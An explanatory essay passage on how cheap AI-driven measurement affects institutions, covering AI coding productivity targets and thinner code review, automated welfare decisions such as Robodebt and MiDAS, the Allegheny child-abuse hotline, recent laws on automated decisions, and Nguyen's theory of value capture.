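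Some of that increase may have come from company-wide changes other than AI. He and colleagues' main estimate of the gain, which compares each developer with her own past and with coworkers in the same month, is 1.46 times. Estimates of the average gain after adoption range from about 14 to 42 percent, depending on the statistical method. The developers weren't randomly assigned to use AI, and the company had generous AI budgets and many new projects, so He and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit for the industry.

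They also checked whether engineers had gamed the target. Output barely changed when the officer announced the target, and rose only as each developer started using AI. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so engineers hadn't split their work into smaller pieces. The added work included proportionally more new features and bug fixes, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain.

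This is decent evidence against deliberate gaming, but AI weakens the check on size. Before AI, an engineer who wanted to inflate her pull request count would have had to split her work, because writing more code took time. On GitHub, AI multiplied lines of code far more than pull requests, so an engineer can now submit more pull requests and make each one longer with little effort. He and colleagues acknowledge that none of their checks measures what the added code accomplishes.

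Indicators of quality hardly changed. The share of pull requests that engineers merged drifted down from 91 to 85 percent, and the share that undid earlier changes stayed about the same. But a merge used to mean that a colleague had probably examined the code, and that changed over the same period:

- The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled.
- The share that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent.
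- The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 percent.
- The share that AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

The merge rate is therefore a weaker measure of quality than it was, because code can now pass review with less human attention. Catalini and colleagues call this problem, in which firms produce more than they can check, the measurability gap. The share of reversals is better evidence, since it depends on faults that someone found later. It suggests that quality didn't drop suddenly, but it misses defects that nobody has noticed and code that will be hard to maintain.

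The two studies are consistent, since the company's increase in pull requests falls within the range we would expect from Demirer and colleagues' results. Demirer and colleagues show that pull requests have grown much more than releases across many developers, but they can't show how a target affects an employer's staff. The study by He and colleagues shows how one company met a target and what happened to its reviews. The researchers can't isolate the target's effect, because it applied to everyone from the same day, and they didn't measure finished products. If the company's output followed the GitHub pattern, doubling its pull requests would have far less than doubled its finished software, but the company would still have met its target.

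### Books and medical bills

Language models tripled the number of new books released on Amazon between 2022 and 2025 while the books' average quality fell, according to a study by Reimers and Waldfogel that Demirer and colleagues cite. Good books didn't necessarily become worse or rarer, since adding many poor ones could lower the average. But a finished book used to show that someone had spent months on it, and a library or employer that counts an author's titles can no longer assume that.

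Medical billing is a harder case because making notes easier to write could make the measure more accurate. American insurers generally pay a doctor more for a visit when her notes show a more complicated case. Writing full notes takes time, so doctors may leave out work they have done. Software that listens to the visit and drafts the notes saves most of that time.

Suppose 40 of a clinic's 100 visits are complicated, but the doctors' own notes support the higher payment for only 30. With the software, the notes support it for 45. Ten of the additional bills correct an old undercount, and five describe ordinary visits as complicated. The insurer sees only that 15 more visits qualify. It can't tell from the notes which of them were complicated, because the software writes all the notes equally thoroughly. To find out, the insurer would have to compare a sample of the notes with recordings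 of the visits.

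## Decisions triggered by a score, and the loss of human discretion

An insurer can catch an inflated medical bill only if someone there has the time to check what was recorded and the authority to refuse payment. If software both reads the notes and pays the bill, nobody is in that position. The fifth step in the argument about AI is that automated decisions remove the people who would notice a failing measure. Whether that happens depends on how an institution connects its scores to its decisions.

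A score may inform a decision-maker who is free to ignore it. It may set a default that the decision-maker can override only by giving reasons or getting a superior's approval. Or it may trigger the decision by itself, so that nobody looks at the case unless the person affected complains.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes how the child-abuse hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses scores both to inform decisions and to set a default. When someone reports possible abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to send an investigator. Since August 2016, a statistical model has scored most calls from 1 to 20, based on how likely the county is to later remove a child from the home or receive another report. The worker can usually disregard the score. But when the model puts the risk of removal at 18 or higher, the worker needs a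 supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

Speeding fines in the Netherlands involve no such worker. A camera photographs the license plate and a computer sends the fine.

### What officials did with their discretion

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky studied police officers, welfare workers and other public employees who deal directly with citizens and have considerable freedom in applying the rules. He argued that their decisions and routines effectively become the policy, whatever the legislature intended. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), Bovens and Zouridis traced how officials at two Dutch agencies lost this freedom as the agencies computerized.

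The agency that awarded student grants used to know most of its applicants, because the same people applied each year. Officials estimated the income of shopkeepers who kept no proper accounts, and sometimes phoned students to ask how they were doing. The first computers, in the mid-1960s, only stored files and printed letters. But automating one step meant standardizing the step before it, so more of the assessment had to fit fixed categories. By the early 1980s officials exercised their judgment largely by pressing a button to accept what the computer proposed. After a new law in 1986 the staff mostly typed in forms, and a person considered an application only if the student objected.

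Bovens and Zouridis call an organization at the end of this process a system-level bureaucracy. The people who design its software hold the real discretion, because they decide what a vague term in the law will mean for every applicant. If they misread a rule, the error affects everyone, not just the people on one official's caseload. In one case, a Dutch court rejected the designers' interpretation of the rules on students' travel expenses.

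Traffic enforcement changed more abruptly. Until 1990 a police officer could let a driver go with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if the driver proved that a road sign had been missing. Under the new system the fine depended only on the driver's speed, and the prosecutor could no longer reduce it, even for a missing sign. At first the penalty notice didn't include the collection agency's phone number, because the agency didn't expect to deal with the public.

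Besides applying the rules, these officials could spot a wrong figure on the form of an applicant they knew, and could weigh facts that the form had no box for, like the missing sign. Because they saw many cases, they could also tell their superiors when a rule was producing absurd results. An institution needs such reports to follow Neth's advice to drop a proxy once things get worse overall. Without them, it has to wait for complaints. The student grant agency reorganized only around 1996, after complaints had piled up and its managers had concluded that it had lost sight of its students.

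### When false alarms outnumber real cases

Suppose a benefits agency runs a check on a million cases, of which 10,000, or 1 percent, involve a real overpayment. The check catches 95 percent of the overpayments and wrongly flags 5 percent of the 990,000 correct cases, so it flags 9,500 people who owe money and 49,500 who don't. About 84 percent of the flags are wrong, although a manager who hears that the check is right 95 percent of the time would probably expect most flags to be correct.

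Now suppose an official reviews each flagged case with other evidence, such as payslips, and makes mistakes at the same rate as the software.

| | People who owe money | People who don't | Share of debts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 9,500 | 49,500 | 84% |
| Software, then an official | 9,025 | 2,475 | 22% |

If each review takes half an hour, the officials need 29,500 hours, the work of about 17 full-time employees. Reviewing all one million cases by hand would take nearly 300 employees, so using software only to choose which cases to review already saves 94 percent of the labor. Removing the 17 officials would save the remaining 6 percent but leave another 47,000 people with debts they don't owe.

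As with the inspectors who visit high-scoring clinics, the second check works this well only if its errors are independent of the first's.

### Robodebt

Australia's government used a scheme known as Robodebt from 2015 to 2019 to recover welfare overpayments. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, heard 115 witnesses. Its overview, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), explains how the scheme worked and why it lasted so long.

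For years, the Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through an agency called Centrelink, had compared the income recipients declared with what their employers reported to the tax office. A mismatch could have an innocent explanation, so each year officials picked about 20,000 of the most suspicious files, read them, contacted the recipients and, if doubts remained, asked the employers for details.

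Robodebt treated the tax record as enough to establish a debt unless the recipient disproved it. A letter told recipients to go online and explain why the record differed from the income they had reported, for work they might have done five years earlier. The department's website had told people to keep their payslips for only six months. If recipients didn't reply, or confirmed the employer's total, the software divided it evenly over the fortnights in the period the employer had given. That was often the whole financial year, since employers didn't have to be more precise.

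Australian law, however, bases the benefit on what a person actually earns each fortnight, so that help arrives when they need it. Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, when they claim benefits. In this simplified example, the benefit is A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

| Per fortnight, in the 13 without work | What happened | What the software assumed |
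|---|---|---|
| Income | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due | A$500 | A$50 |
| Benefit paid | A$500 | A$500 |
| Overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

She declared her income correctly and owes nothing. The software calculates a debt of 13 × A$450, or A$5,850, and adds a 10 percent penalty, for a total of A$6,435. If her employer had reported the exact dates, the average would have been right, because she earned the same amount in every fortnight she worked. Peter Whiteford, a professor who examined averaging for the inquiry, explains on Austaxpolicy that averaging effectively assumed stable earnings all year. That is unlikely for people with irregular hours and for students, whose academic year doesn't match the tax year.

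The expected savings depended on keeping officials out of the process. The department deliberately left the compliance division's phone number off the letters, and its compliance officers had instructions to send callers back to the website. Barnold Law (2022) reproduces testimony from someone who had helped a woman with a Centrelink debt. Centrelink staff said the computer was starting the collection calls and "they can't be overridden". Staff could only reduce what she had to repay.

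In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 percent of recipients had contacted the department. At that rate, the check in the earlier example would leave 29,700 people with false debts even if everyone who replied cleared their name. The department launched the online system anyway in September 2016, without properly evaluating the pilots. It was soon sending 20,000 letters a week, as many as the files its officials used to review in a year. By late January 2017 it had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those in the online system.

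As in Vietnam, many people noticed the problem. In 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that averaging might conflict with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income wouldn't change. In December 2016 the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community organizations, wrote to the minister about the errors, and newspapers reported on false debts and on a young man's suicide. The Commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at that point, but ministers attacked the critics instead.

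The official safeguards did little. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated, relied on what the departments told him, and reported in 2017 that the system's rules matched the law. Ministers cited his report for the next two years. Members of an appeals tribunal repeatedly ruled that averaging couldn't prove a debt, but the department corrected only the debts under appeal. The tribunal didn't publish its rulings, so the department could more easily ignore them in other cases and the public didn't learn of them. In 2018 an outside law firm drafted advice that averaging was not permitted, but nobody had the draft finalized.

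Two Federal Court cases ended the practice. In one, the department recalculated the woman's debt as zero, hoping to end the case before the court could rule on averaging. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised the government that averaging alone couldn't establish a debt, and in November the minister announced that the department would stop relying on it. The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) puts the final cost to the government at A$565 million. According to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*, more than half of the people compensated in the class action got less than A$300 each.

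Robodebt is good evidence that removing officials can do harm, because the department had used the same tax data for years without mass false debts. But Robodebt also changed the burden of proof and the number of cases at the same time. In a manual version the department ran in 2015, staff raised debts from the tax record whenever a recipient didn't answer. Staff who must apply a bad rule are not much better than software that applies it. Recipients lost an official who was expected to find out whether the debt was real.

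The Commission recommended that the agency consult frontline staff when it designs new programs and set up ways for them to report problems. It also recommended that the government publish the rules behind automated decisions and consider giving a body the power to audit them. According to an opinion piece in The New Daily (2026), the government has still not acted on automated decisions, and in some current programs a reviewer who disagrees with a decision can only order the system to make it again.

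### Michigan and the Netherlands

From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a program called MiDAS to accuse people of fraud. The program divided the quarterly wages reported by employers evenly among the weeks, a mistake much like Robodebt's. It sent questionnaires, often to online accounts that former claimants no longer checked, and treated a failure to reply as fraud. People faced penalties of up to four times the benefits in dispute. The state later reviewed 22,427 accusations that the program had made without any human involvement and found no fraud in 93 percent of them.

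In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials did look at the cases. From 2013 the tax authority used a machine-learning model to choose which applications to examine, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. According to Amnesty International, the officials who received the flagged cases had no information about why the model had picked them. Under an all-or-nothing rule, many parents who couldn't prove that they had paid their own share of the childcare costs had to repay the whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros.

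The model affected who came under suspicion, and the rule requiring full repayment ruined them. For years the tax authority and the country's highest administrative court held that the law did not allow a smaller repayment, so people gave up their discretion through their reading of the law, not because of software. The court changed its position in October 2019. A parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later.

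| System | How it reached its result | What a person could do |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch speeding fines | Fixed rules | Look at a case after an appeal |
| Robodebt | Fixed rules | Correct a debt if the recipient supplied evidence |
| MiDAS | Fixed rules | Nothing before the accusation, in the automated cases |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Machine learning, to choose cases | Examine each case, but under an all-or-nothing rule |
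| Allegheny County hotline | Statistical model trained on past cases | Ignore the score, or ask a supervisor if it is very high |

The systems that acted by themselves used simple rules. Per Capita (2023), an Australian think tank, calls Robodebt a simple expert system and says its nickname wrongly suggests a robot that learns. The Royal Commission called Robodebt's automation "extremely rigid", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. These scandals therefore show what happens when an agency acts on a cheap proxy without checking it, but they are not evidence about what modern AI does.

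AI could, however, extend the same arrangement to other kinds of work. Bovens and Zouridis limited their claims to agencies that handle thousands of similar cases under clear if-then rules, and left open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way. Computers could not then judge a lesson or a nurse's notes. Language models can score both, though nobody has shown how well, and an employer could attach automatic consequences to the scores.

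### Amazon's warehouses

Amazon's warehouse software records how fast each worker handles items and how long they go without scanning one, which the company calls "time off task". In 2019 The Verge published documents from a labor dispute at an Amazon warehouse in Baltimore. In one, a lawyer for the company wrote that the system automatically generated warnings and terminations over quality or productivity "without input from supervisors". The documents also showed that the warehouse had dismissed about 300 full-time workers for low productivity in just over a year.

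Amazon denied that an automatic system dismissed anyone. It said that managers could override the process and that it always gave workers support and coaching before dismissing them. Both accounts could be true if the software issued the termination and a manager could stop it. The score would then set a default, and the important figure would be how often managers overrode it, which Amazon didn't publish.

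In 2021 the company began averaging time off task over a longer period to reduce noise. That should protect a worker who had one bad day. It does little for a worker with an unreliable conveyor belt, because her average time off task will be high every month. A supervisor who walks past can see that the belt is the cause.

### The case against discretion

The Dutch officials who used to decide student grants were not always kind or fair. They gave one girl less than a boy would have received because she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education. Two students in the same position could get different amounts depending on who read their files. Similarly, a driver's chance of being let off with a warning depended on the impression he made on the police officer. Bovens and Zouridis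 point out that a computer doesn't take into account whether a student came by car.

They also cite Groothuis and Svensson, who found that the legal quality of decisions improved greatly when software supported the whole decision. Most errors occurred when the software supported only part of the decision, because officials relied on it too heavily. So keeping a person in the process can be worse than full automation if that person relies on the software instead of their own judgment.

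A uniform mistake is also easier to undo. Once the Australian government admitted that averaging was wrong, it could identify and refund everyone the method had harmed. No one could have made a similar list of the students whom Dutch officials had shortchanged over the decades.

Studies of American judges give more reason to doubt the value of human discretion. Many courts show judges a score for the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again if released before trial. De-Arteaga and colleagues summarize research on Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones, which widened the racial gap in detention. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90 percent of the judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10 percent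 did better, so the value of discretion depended heavily on the judge.

### When the score was wrong

A software fault in Allegheny County let De-Arteaga and colleagues study whether people catch a machine's mistakes. For a time, the system fed the model some wrong inputs, often zeros, so call workers saw scores that were too high or too low. The researchers later recalculated what each score should have been and studied the 11,802 calls in which workers had a choice.

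The workers did pay attention to the model. Among calls that should have scored 18 or more for the risk of removal, the share they sent to an investigator rose from 58 percent before the county adopted the model to 71 percent afterward. But they also used their own judgment. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60 percent of those whose score was lower than it should have been, and about 30 percent of the others. The investigations supported these decisions. More than half of the visited families whose scores had been too low went on to receive services, compared with 15 percent of the rest.

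Workers were worse at catching scores that were too high, the error that matters more to someone facing a false accusation. Below the top of the scale, they treated calls with scores that were too high much like correctly scored ones. When the system wrongly labeled a case as needing a supervisor's approval to drop, they sent an investigator 57 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for all cases with that label. Wanting to protect children may explain part of this, since missing an abused child is worse than visiting a family needlessly.

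De-Arteaga and colleagues couldn't test why the workers did so well, but they suggest it may have helped that the workers heard the call itself and could look up the family's records, which showed the correct history even when the model had the wrong one. The workers had also learned the job before the model existed, and the researchers ask whether people hired later would be as good at spotting errors. Many of the mistakes were also small, and even a score based on correct inputs is only a prediction.

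Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) later examined the same hotline in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*. They estimated that if the county had followed the algorithm alone, the share of Black children it investigated would have been 20 percentage points higher than the share of white children. With the workers' decisions the difference was 9 points, so human discretion narrowed the racial gap, the reverse of the Kentucky result.

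The kind of question probably matters as much as the kind of person. Statistics often beat human judgment at predictions, such as whether a defendant will miss a court date. But when the question is about a past fact, such as whether a woman earned money in the second week of March five years ago, an official can often settle it with one call to an employer. Discretion should therefore help most in decisions like Robodebt's, where the department removed it to save money.

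### The law in late 2026

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions for consent, contracts and decisions that a national law authorizes with suitable safeguards, so a legislature can still let a benefits agency automate such decisions.

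In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for institutions to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee sign whatever the software recommends. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The Court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

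The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk systems, including many that assess benefit claims or evaluate employees. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027. The Platform Work Directive, which member states must put into national law by December 2, 2026, covers people who find work through apps, such as drivers and couriers. Under the directive, only a human may suspend or close a worker's account. Companies must also give the people who oversee their software the authority to override it, and may not punish them for doing so.

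California has gone further than most American states. On September 30, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed the No Robo Bosses Act. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) explains its two rules, which take effect on July 1, 2027. An employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If it relies "primarily" on one, a word the law doesn't define, a person must corroborate the result, and the employer can't use a result that person finds inaccurate or misleading. PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human* reports that on the same day Newsom signed a law barring hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment.

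National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) describes software that flags an employee as chronically absent when she is on protected leave. A reviewer who opens her file will see the mistake. But the law lets the reviewer corroborate a result with the same data the software used. An Australian official who checked the debt in the earlier example that way would have found the same A$26,000 in the tax record and confirmed the debt.

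The law covers only discipline and dismissal, so an employer can still let a score set someone's shifts or bonus without anyone reviewing it. A broader bill would also have covered hiring, promotions and job assignments, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). Newsom vetoed that bill in 2025 because of its "overly broad restrictions" on employers, as reported in Mondaq's *California Governor Vetoes Bill That Would Have Required Employers To Provide Notice* (2025).

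Legal protection for individuals may not be enough to stop another Robodebt. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney argues that Australia's reforms protect individual rights better than before but do little about the structural causes of such schemes. He is a former member of the appeals tribunal, and his criticism of averaging helped prompt the 2018 legal advice that the department left in draft.

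## How a metric comes to replace the purpose it stood for

A reviewer who is free to overrule a score will do so only if she has some other idea of what good work is. The pension adviser still knows that careful advice matters, but she cuts back on it because the company pays her for handling calls. In the sixth step of the argument about AI, her idea of good work changes. After years of working under call scores, she may come to think that a good adviser is one with a high score, and then she will no longer feel that she is neglecting anything.

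She rushes her calls in both cases, so they look alike from the outside. One test is to remove the reward and see whether her old behavior returns. If she was only responding to the money, she should take more care once the company goes back to a fixed wage, but if her idea of the job has changed, she should mostly keep rushing.

### Taking the reward away

*A Fine Is a Price* (2000), by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, reports an experiment at ten day-care centers in Israel where some parents collected their children late. Six of the centers began to fine parents who were more than ten minutes late, and late pickups roughly doubled. The centers dropped the fine twelve weeks later, but late pickups did not return to their earlier level. One possible explanation, inferred from the parents' behavior, is that they had seen the extra time as a favor from the teachers and the fine led them to see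 it as a service they could buy. A fine is not a metric, but the experiment shows that an incentive's effects can outlast it.

Institutions are harder to test. The pension company may have spent years hiring people who like fast calls, and the adviser's promotion may still depend on a manager who remembers her scores. She would then keep rushing even if her values had never changed. A newcomer has no old behavior to return to. It might be more useful to play an adviser two recorded calls, one with a high score and bad advice and one with a low score and good advice, and ask which of the two advisers on the recordings she would send her mother to.

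*Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) discusses a case from the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry. The United Nations publishes the Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life. The committee behind it warned in a long report that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Governments largely ignored the report and worked hard to raise their rank, although no material reward depended on it. This comes close to showing that governments had changed their idea of a good life, but a minister can still gain votes or prestige from a better rank, so we can't be sure.

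### Nguyen's argument

Nguyen, a philosopher at the University of Utah, says that value capture happens when someone has rich or still-forming values, her surroundings present a simplified version of them, and that version comes to dominate her decisions without being adapted to her situation. It can also happen to a group, such as a university or a government. His first example is a couple who wore step counters on a vacation in Europe. They skipped the opera because it involved too few steps, and canceled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily step goal. Nguyen guesses that they never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

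Capture begins when people stop asking whether a proxy still serves its purpose. Someone can count her steps to get healthier without being captured, as long as she asks herself after a few months whether she feels any better and puts the counter away if she doesn't.

People can also be captured without knowing it. An academic may still say she cares about truth and wisdom, yet judge her articles by where they appeared and how often others cite them. Nguyen calls this application capture, and he suspects it is as common as the wholesale kind, in which people change what they say they value. If so, asking people about their values will miss much of the capture. Kinnard's generals could tell him that the body counts were inflated, but their answers don't show what they had considered a good week while in command.

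His argument that capture does harm has five parts:

1. People and groups live better by values that they have adjusted in response to their own experience.
2. Large institutions need measures that staff in many places can apply in the same way and that administrators can add up.
3. Such measures have to leave out whatever depends on local knowledge, and the people who live under them can't alter them.
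4. Someone who adopts one of these measures as her own value, exactly as it stands, stops adjusting.
5. She will therefore tend to end up with values that suit her worse than the ones she could have worked out, even if she chose the measure freely.

The first premise comes from the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who thinks that we try out values and learn from boredom or interest whether they fit. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he tried to advance on the sport's standard difficulty scale, as most beginners do, and was miserable. He began to look for elegant climbs instead, and flourished. He had a similar experience with journal rankings. According to the podcast 99% Invisible, nobody had told him to care about them, but he picked up the habit from how philosophers talked. He grew so bored with his work that he nearly left the profession before he went back to what made him curious. His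 career still depended on publishing, so capture can end even while the reward remains.

Nguyen doesn't think value capture is always wrong. He treats it as giving up good fit in exchange for efficiency, and most of his examples are about a person's own flourishing. To apply his argument to a hospital, we have to assume that its staff know things about good care that head office can't put on a form, and that patients lose out when staff stop using that knowledge.

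### Why numbers travel and what they lose

Nguyen's second and third premises rely on *Trust in Numbers* (1995) by Theodore Porter, a historian of quantification. Porter compares written judgments with numbers. A written judgment can be subtle, but a reader needs to know a good deal about the situation to understand it, and administrators can't add up a thousand of them. A number loses most of the context, so people who have little in common can share it.

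Porter gives the example of how the English measured land. A hide was the amount of land that would support a family, so it was larger where the soil was poor, while an acre is the same size everywhere. Suppose a family needs 40 acres in a river valley and 160 on a dry hillside. If a king gives two soldiers 100 acres each, the soldier in the valley gets two and a half hides and the one on the hillside gets less than two-thirds of one. The hide is the fairer measure, but only people who know the local soil and weather can say how big a hide is, and an official in a distant capital can't check their answer.

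Nguyen thinks that telling institutions to choose better metrics misses the problem, because what makes the acre a poor guide to a family's needs is also why the king's officials prefer it. In an interview with the magazine Persuasion, he says he is interested in which measures typically get the attention of large institutions, which is a different question from how good a measure could be.

Letting people design their own metrics helps only partly. Nguyen took part in a campaign by his university's humanities departments to protect themselves from budget cuts. They agreed to ask for 5 percent more faculty positions and, in the long run, a 20 percent increase in the representation of people of color. He also wanted to ask for creative work and varied intellectual interests, but representatives who changed every few years could not have tracked those. Although nobody imposed the targets, the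 campaign's size was enough to exclude goals its members couldn't count.

### Why people take numbers to heart

An employee could put the metric in her reports and otherwise ignore it, but Nguyen gives several reasons why people often don't. Psychologists have found that we are more inclined to believe a statement if it is easy to process, for instance because it is familiar or printed in a legible font. Nguyen suggests that we believe numbers more readily for the same reason, since nearly everyone finds them familiar. The font experiments did not test this extension of the research.

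Nguyen also thinks that clear values are pleasant. In a game, players know what they are trying to do and how well they have done it, which is rarely true of raising a child or running a school. A metric brings some of that clarity to ordinary work. When everyone in an office accepts the same metric, they no longer have to explain themselves. In his experience, a group can agree that it cares most about fostering curiosity and still base its daily decisions on whatever clear numbers it has.

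Nguyen argues in *Objectivity Laundering*, an excerpt from his book *The Score* (2026), that exact arithmetic can hide a choice about values. In 1948 a cost-benefit analysis for the US National Park Service priced a visitor's enjoyment of a park at 12.5 cents a day. The calculations that used this price could be correct, but someone had simply picked the price. Similarly, spending $1,000 to get $1,100 next year is worthwhile if an analyst discounts the future by 5 percent a year, but not if the rate is 20 percent. No measurement can show which rate is right.

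A choice about values can also come before the measuring starts. Professional tasters usually score wine without food, because the scores would vary too much if a wine were superb with one dish and dull with another. High scores raise sales, so many winemakers have turned to big, fruity wines that do well in tastings but respond less to food. As with the German forests, measuring changed the thing being measured. It also changed what newcomers know to want, since people who grow up with these wines may never learn that a wine can change with each dish.

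### Distrust and audit

Porter also argued that officials who can't rely on other people's trust use numbers to protect themselves, even when they know that the numbers are poor, because they can then attribute a decision to the calculation instead of their own judgment. The US Army Corps of Engineers developed increasingly elaborate cost-benefit analyses to defend its dams and flood works in Congress against rival agencies and hostile businesses. French state engineers had more prestige and security, so they could rely more on their own judgment.

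If Porter is right, the demand for numbers comes from distrust as much as from low cost. Cheap AI measurement would spread fastest where managers, voters or insurers already distrust the people doing the work, and might change little elsewhere.

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting professor Michael Power described where such distrust can lead. He studied how auditing in Britain had spread since the 1980s from company accounts to universities, hospitals and local government. Auditors could rarely judge teaching or medical care, so they often checked whether an institution had a proper system for checking itself. Institutions responded by producing records that auditors could inspect. Power distinguished two results. Staff may keep the paperwork apart from their real work, which wastes time but leaves their idea of the job intact. Or the values of the audit may spread into the work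 until staff judge themselves by what an auditor can verify. The second result is value capture, which the first helps to prevent.

### Law school rankings

*Engines of Anxiety* (2016), by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, is the best-known study of institutions that failed to limit a metric's influence. It is about American law schools, which *U.S. News & World Report* ranks mainly on the grades and test scores of incoming students and the employment of graduates. The book draws on more than 200 interviews with administrators, teachers, students and others, and on online discussions among applicants.

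According to Nguyen's summary, schools had pursued different missions before the rankings, such as research, corporate law or serving poor communities nearby. A school that kept to a mission outside the formula fell in the rankings, and then lost donations and applicants. Most schools gave up their distinctive missions and changed their admissions and teaching to suit the formula. Many moved scholarship money from students who needed it to students with high test scores. Some placed applicants with low scores in part-time programs, which the formula left out at the time. Admitting more students with low scores could lower a school's rank, and *Rankings and Diversity*, an overview of the research by Espeland and Sauder, reports administrators' and teachers' concerns about the effect on diversity.

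Schools also looked for ways to count their graduates as employed. By 2016 *U.S. News* and the American Bar Association had tightened the rules, so a job at a beauty salon no longer counted the same as one at a law firm. In an interview that GSRA (2016) reposted, Sauder said people found ways around each improvement to the measure.

Sauder and Espeland's earlier article, *The discipline of rankings*, examines why law schools didn't just satisfy outsiders on paper and carry on as before, as organizations often do. The ABA Journal, a magazine for lawyers, reports that they interviewed 137 administrators and faculty members for it. Most schools had strategies for manipulating their rank, many spent heavily to compete with one another, and the rankings influenced even trivial decisions. Sauder and Espeland explain this with the philosopher Michel Foucault's account of discipline, in which constant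 observation against a common standard leads people to police themselves. They conclude that rankings "simultaneously seduce and coerce" (quoted on the legal blog Balkinization, 2009).

Coercion is easier to establish than capture. A dean who loses donors when her school drops three places has good reason to chase the ranking whatever she thinks of it, and Nguyen accepts that perverse incentives could explain what the schools did. He sees the applicants as the clear case of capture. Most of them seemed to care about the rankings directly, not only because employers do, and to assume that the point of applying was to get into the "best" school. But these applicants were posting in online forums, and people who do that are probably more preoccupied with rank than other applicants.

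The study also has no comparison group of unranked schools, and nobody could remove the reward, because it came from thousands of applicants, donors and employers. It is strong evidence that a metric can reorganize institutions that never agreed to it. The evidence that deans forgot what their schools were for is weaker, because a dean who describes how she games a ranking evidently still knows that a higher rank is different from her school's purpose.

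### What AI might add

AI could make capture more likely in two ways, though both are conjecture. First, it could deliver scores much more often. A law school gets its rank once a year, but an adviser whose software scores every call might see 200 scores a week. If clear feedback attracts people as Nguyen says, she would have fewer chances to form her own view of how a call went. Second, the scoring form contains choices about values, such as how much an apology counts compared with correct advice, and she may never learn who made them.

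AI could also lead managers to read summaries of the work instead of observing it. A supervisor who listened to ten calls a week heard things that the scoring form had no box for. If she now reads an automatic summary of 2,000 calls, she sees her advisers' work mostly through the categories that someone chose for the software. Supervisors who start after the change may never listen to a call, so they may not know what the summary leaves out.

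Language models could have the opposite effect by weakening the second premise. If a model can combine thousands of written judgments, a university could ask teachers to describe each student's work in their own words and still get an overview. The overview would lose some context too, and readers may notice the loss less in fluent prose than in a bare number.

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is thin. An essay from The Conversation, carried by the Indian newspaper DT Next, applies *The Score* to the token leaderboards. It reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Shopify and the investment firm Sequoia were also said to monitor AI use and reward heavy users. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips process about 80 percent of tokens, imagines employees negotiating large token budgets along with their salaries. The essay argues that token use now serves as an answer to what work is worth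 doing.

Some executives may see it that way, but the employees' behavior suggests otherwise. Someone who has an agent do pointless tasks to raise her token count knows the tasks are pointless, so gaming is a sign that she has not been captured. Meta also dropped token counts from its reviews within months, whereas capture should take longer and be harder to see.

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether AI scores or summaries change what employees or managers think their work is for. A company could run one cheaply by hiding the scores in randomly chosen branches for six months and having experienced advisers judge the advice without knowing which branch each call came from. *Automated Influence and Value Collapse* (White, 2024) is a philosophical argument about recommender systems, which select what people see online, and not a study of institutions.

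### In defense of metrics

Measurement can reveal neglect that professionals miss or excuse. In 2001, a public inquiry into children's heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary, in England, reported that 30 to 35 more babies had died there after open-heart surgery between 1991 and 1995 than would have died in a typical unit. Stephen Bolsin, an anesthetist, had collected figures and raised concerns while the surgery continued. The professionals' richer understanding of their work had not protected the children. But Bolsin used his figures to find out what was going wrong, and a metric used in this controlled way carries little risk of replacing the purpose it stands for.

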